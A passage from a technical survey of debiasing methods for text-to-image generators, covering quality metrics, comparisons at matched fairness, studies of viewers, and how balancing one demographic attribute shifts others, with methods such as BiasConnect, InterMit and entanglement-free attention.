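Shi and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion with prompts for doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists, but their reference set was FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. An image that lost its stethoscope or helmet could therefore move closer to the reference set while matching the prompt less well.

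CLIP score uses the prompt but scores each image separately, so a hundred nearly identical images of doctors can all score well. It also has the gender associations that Kuchlous, Li and Wang measured, so a small drop in the score after debiasing may mean only that the model now draws female doctors and male nurses.

Some papers also report CLIP-I, which measures the similarity between each debiased image and the original, so a method that changes nothing gets a perfect score. On race, Shi and colleagues report 0.910 for DiffLens and 0.821 for the learned directions, but DiffLens also left much more of the skew in place. Part of its higher similarity may come from changing fewer of the people depicted.

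Variety has to be measured separately because FID alone does not show whether images have become more or less varied. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct images a set contains, and precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones. In one *Debias Anything* experiment, increasing the strength of a competing diversity method raised the Vendi score from 6.5 to 7.3, while precision fell from 0.81 to 0.77 and FID rose from 19.2 to 23.8.

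Aesthetic predictors can also fail to penalise visible defects, as the one that Hong, Kao and colleagues tested often did. The nearly constant aesthetic scores in HoloFair therefore don't rule out damaged hands or faces.

### Comparing quality at matched fairness

Most debiasing methods have an adjustable strength, and each strength gives a different combination of fairness and quality. If researchers compare methods at only one strength each, they can't tell whether a method preserves quality because it is better or because they applied it more weakly.

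On Stable Diffusion 3, FairFlow at its default strength had a lower gender fairness score than Fair Diffusion (0.597 compared with 0.648) but much higher quality. At a higher strength, FairFlow's fairness score was 0.621, with a MUSIQ of 0.656 and a CLIP score of 0.685, compared with 0.484 and 0.583 for Fair Diffusion. This second comparison is stronger evidence of FairFlow's quality advantage because the two methods' fairness scores are closer.

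Stronger steering doesn't always increase fairness. When FairFlow steered gender and race together, the higher strength setting lowered fairness from 0.494 to 0.336 and the MUSIQ image-quality score from 0.670 to 0.551.

To compare its method with Balancing Act at similar fairness, *Debias Anything* ran Balancing Act at its published setting on a generator of celebrity faces, then reduced its own guidance until the two methods had similar FDs. The comparison also includes Score Guidance, which steers part of each batch towards example images. Lower values are better for all metrics, and each FID uses a reference set balanced for the relevant attribute.

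| Method | Gender FD | Gender FID | Race FD | Race FID | Eyeglasses FD | Eyeglasses FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.257 | 54.9 | 0.606 | 62.8 | 0.666 | 73.9 |
| Balancing Act | 0.043 | 50.1 | 0.182 | 52.0 | 0.187 | 50.5 |
| *Debias Anything*, matched to Balancing Act | 0.057 | 50.7 | 0.159 | 54.2 | 0.183 | 45.4 |
| The same, also rewarding less typical images | 0.050 | 48.7 | 0.147 | 52.7 | 0.184 | 45.2 |
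| Stronger guidance in *Debias Anything*, set for fairness | 0.008 | 50.7 | 0.008 | 58.2 | 0.065 | 59.8 |
| Score Guidance | 0.001 | 64.7 | 0.012 | 65.4 | 0.075 | 66.8 |

In the fairness setting, *Debias Anything* is fairer than Balancing Act for race and eyeglasses but has a worse FID, so this setting alone does not show which method is better. At matched fairness, the two have similar FID for gender and race, and *Debias Anything* is about five points better for eyeglasses. Near parity, its FID is 7 to 14 points better than Score Guidance's. Each result comes from a single run of 10,000 images, so differences of a point or two may not be reliable.

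Even when two methods are equally fair, which one preserves quality better can depend on the measure. In Shi and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion, DiffLens and the fine-tuned model of Shen and colleagues happened to reach almost the same gender FD. DiffLens had a much better FID (112.8 versus 161.5), but the fine-tuned model's images stayed closer to the originals (CLIP-I of 0.878 versus 0.850). The ranking could also change at another level of fairness. On the face generator, Shi and colleagues found that Balancing Act and another rival method worked well near a 50/50 split but lost quality when aiming for a heavily uneven one, while DiffLens preserved quality better. A full comparison would plot quality against fairness for every method over a range of debiasing strengths.

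### Human ratings

Neither HoloFair nor the FairFlow study asked people to rate the debiased images. The available human ratings come from tests of individual methods, and they suggest that prompt fidelity can drop even when the images still look good. Raters thought FairT2I and Fair Mapping followed prompts less well than the original models, although FairT2I maintained image quality. Spatially gated steering showed no clear loss of prompt fidelity. These studies used different generators and questions, so their ratings can't be used to rank the methods either.

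### Whether balanced images change viewers

Some loss of quality might be worth accepting if balanced images reduce prejudice. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2025), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, tested whether they do in preregistered randomised trials. Seeing inclusive generated faces reduced participants' racial and gender biases, and seeing non-inclusive ones increased them. Telling participants that the faces were AI-generated made no detectable difference, so labelling images may do little to counter the effect of a skewed set.

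Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between people's beliefs and the images they usually see. But answers in a survey experiment may not reflect lasting attitudes or behaviour, and users normally see generated faces among many other pictures. The trials also compared sets of faces rather than debiasing methods, so they can't show how much image quality is worth giving up for fairness.

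AlDahoul and colleagues also built a debiased version of SDXL. They fine-tuned 12 sets of added weights, one for each combination of six races and two genders, and picked a set at random for each image. Across eight professions and eight descriptions such as "intelligent", the standard deviation of the gender shares fell from 40.3 to 2.7 percentage points.

A model that shows each group equally often can still draw everyone in a group alike. SDXL showed nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional clothes. If a developer only raised the number of Middle Eastern men, users would see this stereotype more often. AlDahoul and colleagues therefore developed a separate model to vary the faces within each race.

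Generated images can also influence which pictures people choose to use. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults, who were more likely to select stereotyped images when more of the options were stereotyped. Making people aware of the stereotypes could lead them to avoid images they considered harmful, but it didn't stop them from choosing stereotyped images they considered harmless.

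## How correcting one attribute shifts others

A debiasing method can preserve image quality and still change attributes the developer did not mean to change. Balancing ethnicity may produce more men than before, or give people of different races different surroundings. Some of these side effects follow from simple arithmetic, and others from how a particular method alters the image.

### Why balancing one attribute moves another

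Let *a* be the attribute being corrected, such as ethnicity, and *b* another attribute, such as gender. The share of each value of *b* is:

p(b | prompt) = Σₐ p(a | prompt) × p(b | a, prompt)

Balancing ethnicity replaces the model's distribution over ethnic groups, p(a | prompt), with equal shares. The overall share of men stays the same if every group has the same proportion of men, but usually changes if the proportion differs between groups.

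Suppose a model's images of "an athlete" have the following mix:

| Group | Share of images before | Share after balancing | Men within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 25% | 50% |
| Black | 10% | 25% | 60% |
| East Asian | 10% | 25% | 90% |
| South Asian | 10% | 25% | 100% |

Before the correction, 60% of the athletes are men (0.7 × 50% + 0.1 × 60% + 0.1 × 90% + 0.1 × 100%). Afterwards, 75% are men, which is the unweighted average of the last column. Balancing ethnicity has therefore made gender more skewed.

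The shift can't exceed the share of images that change group (45% here) multiplied by the largest difference in *b* between groups (50 points), or 22.5 points. Side effects are therefore likely to be worst when the original images are heavily skewed and the groups differ a lot. They can also be helpful. If the four groups had averaged 50% men, balancing ethnicity would have balanced gender too.

This calculation assumes that the correction leaves p(b | a, prompt) unchanged, but real methods often change it. For example, the prompt "an Asian athlete" may produce a different gender mix from that among the Asian people generated by the prompt "an athlete". The same arithmetic applies to filters, and may explain why removing sexual images from DALL·E 2's training data made its images of chief executives more uniformly male.

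### Side effects measured in image generators

Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, measured how often correcting one attribute worsens bias in another. They used ITI-GEN, which adds learned tokens to the prompt, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 26 occupations, correcting eight attributes one at a time: gender, age, ethnicity, body type, disability, clothing, emotion and environment (indoors or outdoors). In 29.4% of cases, the correction moved another attribute further from equal shares.

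That percentage counts every negative change, however small. Even if a correction had no effect on another attribute, random variation between batches could make the second batch look slightly worse in up to half of all cases. The figure therefore can't show how often the harm was real or large.

When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to balance race alone, its gender bias rose from 0.67 to 0.74, although scores varied so much between the 50 test occupations that chance may account for part of the rise. Fine-tuning it to balance gender and race together reduced the share of older people in its images from 20.2% to 14.7%. The formula would predict such a drop if the older people in the original model's images were mostly white men.

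Researchers have found similar effects in classifiers. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), a paper about language models, cites a study in which improving fairness for one attribute reduced it for others in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in up to 88.3%. Another study it cites found that the damage depended on the debiasing method and, above all, on how strongly the attributes were correlated. The role of correlation carries over to image generators, but the percentages don't, because classifiers make decisions about people instead of drawing them.

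### Intersectional Sensitivity

Shukla and colleagues built a tool called BiasConnect to predict side effects before a developer applies a correction. To estimate how balancing attribute *x* would affect attribute *y*, it works as follows:

1. The generator makes 48 images from a neutral prompt, and 48 from each version of the prompt that names a value of *x*, such as "a photo of an Asian athlete".
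2. A vision-language model, MiniGPT-v2, answers a multiple-choice question about each attribute in every image.
3. BiasConnect pools the images from the second set of prompts in equal numbers, as if the developer had balanced *x*.
4. It compares how far *y* is from its target in the neutral images and in the pooled ones.

The result is the Intersectional Sensitivity:

IS_xy = d_y(before) − d_y(after balancing x)

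Here d_y is the Wasserstein distance from the target, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to match another. BiasConnect scales it from 0 (on target) to 1. A positive IS means balancing *x* also improves *y*, and a negative IS means it makes *y* worse.

With two groups and a 50/50 target, d is the difference between their shares. In the athlete example, the gender split goes from 60/40 (d = 0.2) to 75/25 (d = 0.5), so the IS for the effect of ethnicity on gender is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. With more than two groups, the distance can depend on the order in which the categories are numbered. This makes sense for age groups, which have a natural order, but not for ethnicities.

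Shukla and colleagues found an IS of −0.40 for the same pair of attributes in generated images of athletes, largely because the generator drew South Asian athletes mostly as men. *Bias Connect* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, scored this example −0.198 because it did not rescale the distance. The IS was positive (0.31) for clothing and expression in Stable Diffusion 3.5's images of librarians. The model drew informally dressed librarians as happier, so varying their clothes also varied their expressions.

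To check the predictions, Shukla and colleagues corrected each attribute with ITI-GEN and recalculated the IS from the new images. Predicted and observed values had an average correlation of 0.65, with 0.91 for musicians. In the earlier paper, the correlation for pharmacists was only 0.399. When they corrected attributes by changing the prompt instead, the correlation was 0.95, but this is a weak test because BiasConnect uses almost the same prompts to make its predictions.

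Even the figure of 0.65 probably overstates how well BiasConnect predicts side effects, because the predicted and observed IS both use the same d_y(before) and so tend to rise and fall together. If the starting distance, the predicted later distance and the observed later distance were independent and had equal variance, the correlation would be 0.5 even though the prediction contained no information about the outcome.

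### Errors and changes of target

Labelling mistakes also affect the IS. Suppose that in the athlete example the vision-language model gets gender wrong 10% of the time for both men and women. The measured share of men would then be 58% before the correction and 70% after, giving an IS of −0.24 instead of −0.3. For two groups with the same error rate *e*, labelling mistakes multiply the score by 1 − 2*e*. Shukla and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes by replacing answers at random. Changing 5% of the answers altered IS values by 10%, and changing 10% altered them by 17.3%. They expect the real error rate to be below the 18% found in an earlier study that used the same model.

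They also tried using fewer images. Removing 8 of the 48 changed the IS by 10.5%, and removing 32 changed it by 31.3%. They conclude that the method tolerates moderate reductions, but this test only compares smaller samples with the full 48, so it doesn't show whether 48 are enough. In the athlete example, the 95% interval around −0.3 would run from about −0.6 to 0, mostly because 48 neutral images give a rough estimate of the original gender split. A developer who wants to act on a single IS value needs several hundred neutral images.

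Changing the target can reverse the sign of the score even if the images stay the same. If the target in the athlete example were 75% men, perhaps to match the membership of a sports federation, gender would start 0.3 from the target on the same scale and end on it, so an IS of −0.3 would become +0.3.

Shukla and colleagues saw an even larger reversal when they changed the target from equal shares to the mix in 48 photographs of computer programmers from Google Images. For the generator Kandinsky 2.2, the effect of balancing clothing on clothing itself went from +0.88 to −0.79. Most of the real programmers were dressed informally, so an equal mix of formal and informal clothes moved the images away from the new target. Although this is an attribute's effect on itself, it depends on the choice of target just as side effects do.

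### Choosing what to correct next

InterMit, also by Shukla and colleagues, uses these scores to decide which attribute to correct and when to stop. The user chooses the attributes that matter, sets a target for each, and assigns priorities that add up to 1. The remaining bias is:

τ = Σ_y priority_y × d_y

If τ is above a threshold, which Shukla and colleagues set at 0.35, InterMit gives every possible correction *x* a score:

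score_x = Σ_y priority_y × IS_xy

InterMit first corrects the attribute whose correction is predicted to lower τ the most. It then generates new images, recalculates everything and repeats until τ is below the threshold.

Suppose a user gives gender and age equal priority, and they start at distances of 0.2 and 0.6, so τ is 0.4. Possible scores are:

| Attribute to correct | Effect on gender | Effect on age | Score |
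|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.05 |
| Age | 0 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Ethnicity | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.05 |

InterMit would correct age first. If the prediction is right, τ falls to 0.15 and the process stops, leaving gender at 60/40. InterMit can also correct an attribute the user did not list, as it did with emotion for social workers.

Because τ is an average, it can be low even when one attribute is severely skewed. With five attributes of equal priority, τ could be below 0.35 even if one attribute remained completely one-sided.

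Shukla and colleagues compared InterMit with ITI-GEN on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a random choice of two to five attributes for each of the 26 occupations:

| Measure | ITI-GEN | InterMit |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining bias (τ) | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Attributes corrected per prompt | 3.15 | 2.38 |
| Images that show a person | 92.8% | 99% |
| Automatic image-quality score | 0.73 | 0.82 |

InterMit left less bias than ITI-GEN on average, though not for social workers (0.24 compared with 0.18). For some occupations, InterMit never reached its threshold even after correcting every attribute on the list, leaving bias of 0.46 for computer programmers and 0.69 for chefs.

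The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the selection rule, because InterMit wrote attributes into the prompt whereas ITI-GEN used learned tokens. ITI-GEN is also limited to three attributes at a time, and Shukla and colleagues overrode that limit. A fairer test would use the same correction method with and without the selection rule.

The base model dates from 2022, and newer generators usually follow detailed prompts more closely. InterMit reduced τ to 0.27 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but that test used different prompts and priorities and did not compare InterMit with ITI-GEN.

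### Balanced totals and missing groups

Correcting attributes separately can also leave out whole groups of people. A set of images showing 50 white women and 50 Black men is balanced by gender and by race but contains no Black women and no white men. With both totals fixed at 50/50, the number of Black women could be anything from 0 to 50. Balancing gender and race jointly requires 25 images of each combination.

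This pattern appears in real generators. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 faces with four Western and four Chinese models. Every model strongly overrepresented young people, but young Black women made up only 1.3% of the faces on average, about a quarter of the share expected from an unbiased generator. Wei and colleagues note that audits of single attributes miss this shortage.

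Helping one group can reduce the representation of subgroups that were already rare, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes as a "debiasing paradox". Suppose a developer raises the share of Black people in an image generator's output from 10% to 50%. If nearly all the added people are men, and they replace many of the women in other groups, the total share of women falls.

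Balancing every combination avoids these problems, but the number of combinations multiplies with each attribute. The table uses the values in Shukla and colleagues' prompts:

| Attributes balanced together | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Gender (2 values) | 2 |
| Adding age (3) | 6 |
| Adding ethnicity (6) | 36 |
| Adding body type (3) | 108 |
| Adding environment (2) and clothing (2) | 432 |
| Adding emotion (4) and disability (4) | 6,912 |

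A batch of 48 images is too small to show two people from each of the 36 combinations in the third row. Checking only pairs of values, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, takes much less work, since the full list has only 289 pairs. But balanced pairs don't guarantee that every larger combination appears. With three attributes of two values each, all pairs can appear equally often while four of the eight combinations are missing.

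### Background, dress and expression

A correction can also change parts of the picture unrelated to the person's identity. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, give the example of the prompt "face of successful man with his house". When Unified Concept Editing (UCE) and the learned-directions method changed the man's race, they also changed the house, placing some racial groups in poorer or run-down housing. Both methods improved the racial balance of the images but introduced a new stereotype about wealth.

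Facial expression is tied to demographics too. Wei and colleagues found that adding negative emotions such as sadness or fear to a prompt shifted the faces towards white, middle-aged men. A developer who varied expressions to make portraits less uniformly cheerful could therefore also change the gender, race and age of the people shown.

Entanglement-free attention, the method that Park, Lee and colleagues propose, tries to change the person and leave everything else alone. In cross-attention, where regions of the image attend to the words of the prompt, the method adds the words for a chosen group, such as "a female person", and a small network decides how much attention each region pays to them:

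output = softmax([QKᵀ/√d, AP(z)]) × [V, Vₐ]

Q holds the queries from the image regions z. K and V are the keys and values of the user's prompt, and Vₐ holds the values of the added words. The scaling factor √d depends on the length of the keys. AP is the small network, with three convolutional layers. Training updates only AP and leaves the original model's weights unchanged.

To train it for "female", Park, Lee and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate 2,000 images of women, and used a segmentation model to outline the person in each. They then added noise to the images and trained AP in two situations:

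- The prompt says "female". The image already has the right attribute, so the loss penalises any attention to the added words.
- The prompt says "male". The model has to restore the original woman despite the prompt, but the loss only counts errors inside her outline. A penalty discourages attention to the added words anywhere else.

AP thus learns to act strongly when the image is heading towards the other gender and to do little when no change is needed. During generation, the system picks a group at random for each image and doesn't need an outline.

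Park, Lee and colleagues tested the method on 36 occupations with 160 images each. The table shows their results for prompts that included a setting, such as a nurse in a hospital. Skew is again the largest gap between any group's share and an equal share, on a scale from 0 to 1. PSNR measures, in decibels, how well the area outside the person matches the original image. DINO similarity compares the whole picture with the original, including clothes and equipment. Higher values are better for both PSNR and DINO similarity.

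| Method | Skew, race | PSNR | DINO | Skew, gender and race | PSNR | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | – | – | 0.50 | – | – |
| UCE | 0.41 | 17.8 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 16.8 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuning (Shen and colleagues) | 0.37 | 16.5 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 17.2 | 0.80 |
| Learned directions | 0.23 | 13.7 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 13.7 | 0.48 |
| Entanglement-free attention | 0.06 | 28.6 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 23.8 | 0.90 |

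A 10-decibel difference means a tenfold difference in squared error, so for race the method changed the background far less than UCE did, while also leaving much less skew. Correcting gender and race together roughly tripled the squared error compared with correcting race alone, but the result was still better than any other method's.

The outlines mattered less than the design might suggest. In a test on gender with simpler prompts, training without them lowered PSNR from 32.5 to 29.3, and removing the penalty for unnecessary attention lowered it further, to 27.8. The rest of the protection probably comes from cross-attention, which already links words about people mostly to the regions that show them.

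The method avoids the side effect in the athlete example because it keeps other attributes unchanged. If it changed each athlete's ethnicity but not their gender, the images would still show 60% men. But it also preserves skew in any attribute the developer did not list. Clothes are harder to preserve and check than backgrounds because they fall inside the person's outline, which the training penalty and PSNR don't cover. DINO similarity covers clothes only as part of the whole image.

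The gain in fairness was much smaller in an outside test. When Chen and colleagues ran the method on the same generator for HoloFair, the diversity score on neutral prompts rose from 0.671 to 0.722, where 1 means equal shares across gender, age and race. The two studies used different prompts and classifiers, and Park, Lee and colleagues relied on CLIP to label the images. Their figures for the background don't depend on those labels, so the evidence that the method limits unwanted changes is stronger than the evidence that it achieves near-perfect balance.

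### The cost of joint correction

Correcting several attributes together often works better than correcting them one by one. Shen and colleagues' jointly trained model had less gender bias and less racial bias than either of their single-attribute models, and Fair-GRPO scored higher with all three of its rewards than with any one. Joint correction may still be impractical for a long list of attributes, because each combination needs its own data.

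For a joint version of their method covering gender, four races and two age groups, Park, Lee and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of 16 combinations. The total of 16,000 images is manageable, and the finished system added only 0.29 seconds to the 3.69 seconds needed for each image. At 1,000 images per combination, the 6,912 combinations in Shukla and colleagues' list would require almost seven million images.

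Real photographs are harder to collect. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, used a public collection of chest X-rays in which the rarest combinations of age, sex and race had only 47 to 92 training images each. When a rare disease was also specified, many combinations had no images, so reweighting could not help them.

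CompDiff, a model that generates X-rays, learns age, sex and race separately and combines them when it generates an image. To test this, researchers removed 16 combinations from the training data and compared CompDiff's images of those groups with real X-rays. Averaged over three training runs, its images were closer to the real ones than those of two rival models for all 16 groups. However, the 95% interval for its average advantage over one rival, which reweighted the training loss, just included zero. Two radiologists who did not know which model had made each image also rated CompDiff's as the most realistic of the three. Combining separately learned attributes may be harder for portraits, because the stereotypes about older Black women, for example, are not simply the sum of those about older people, Black people and women.

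Labelling errors are another limit, and small ones matter more for rare groups. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the images, and a classifier recognises all of its members but also assigns 2% of everyone else to it. About two-thirds of the people labelled as members would then be mislabelled. A method trained on those labels could appear to correct the group's underrepresentation while adding few people who look like its members.

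A developer also has to choose a target share for each combination of attributes. *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (2026) multiplies the targets for the individual attributes, so 50% women and 25% for each of four races gives 12.5% to each combination. This is a natural way to extend parity, but it doesn't suit proportional representation, because real attributes are often correlated. Women outnumber men among the very old, for instance, so multiplying population-wide shares would produce too few very old women.

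Embedding arithmetic needs less data because it builds a vector for each combination from a few text prompts. Sambandham and Schön tested the vectors for combined gender and race on four more professions, including carpenter and judge, with 100 images each. Racial variety increased for all four, and the images still matched the profession almost as well as before. However, the method can only add what the text encoder and generator already associate with a phrase such as "Black female", so it can't correct a stereotyped depiction of that group.

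Most developers can realistically correct gender, a few racial groups and broad age bands jointly. They can check other attributes, such as dress, expression and setting, for side effects without balancing every combination, if they generate enough images to distinguish a real shift from chance.
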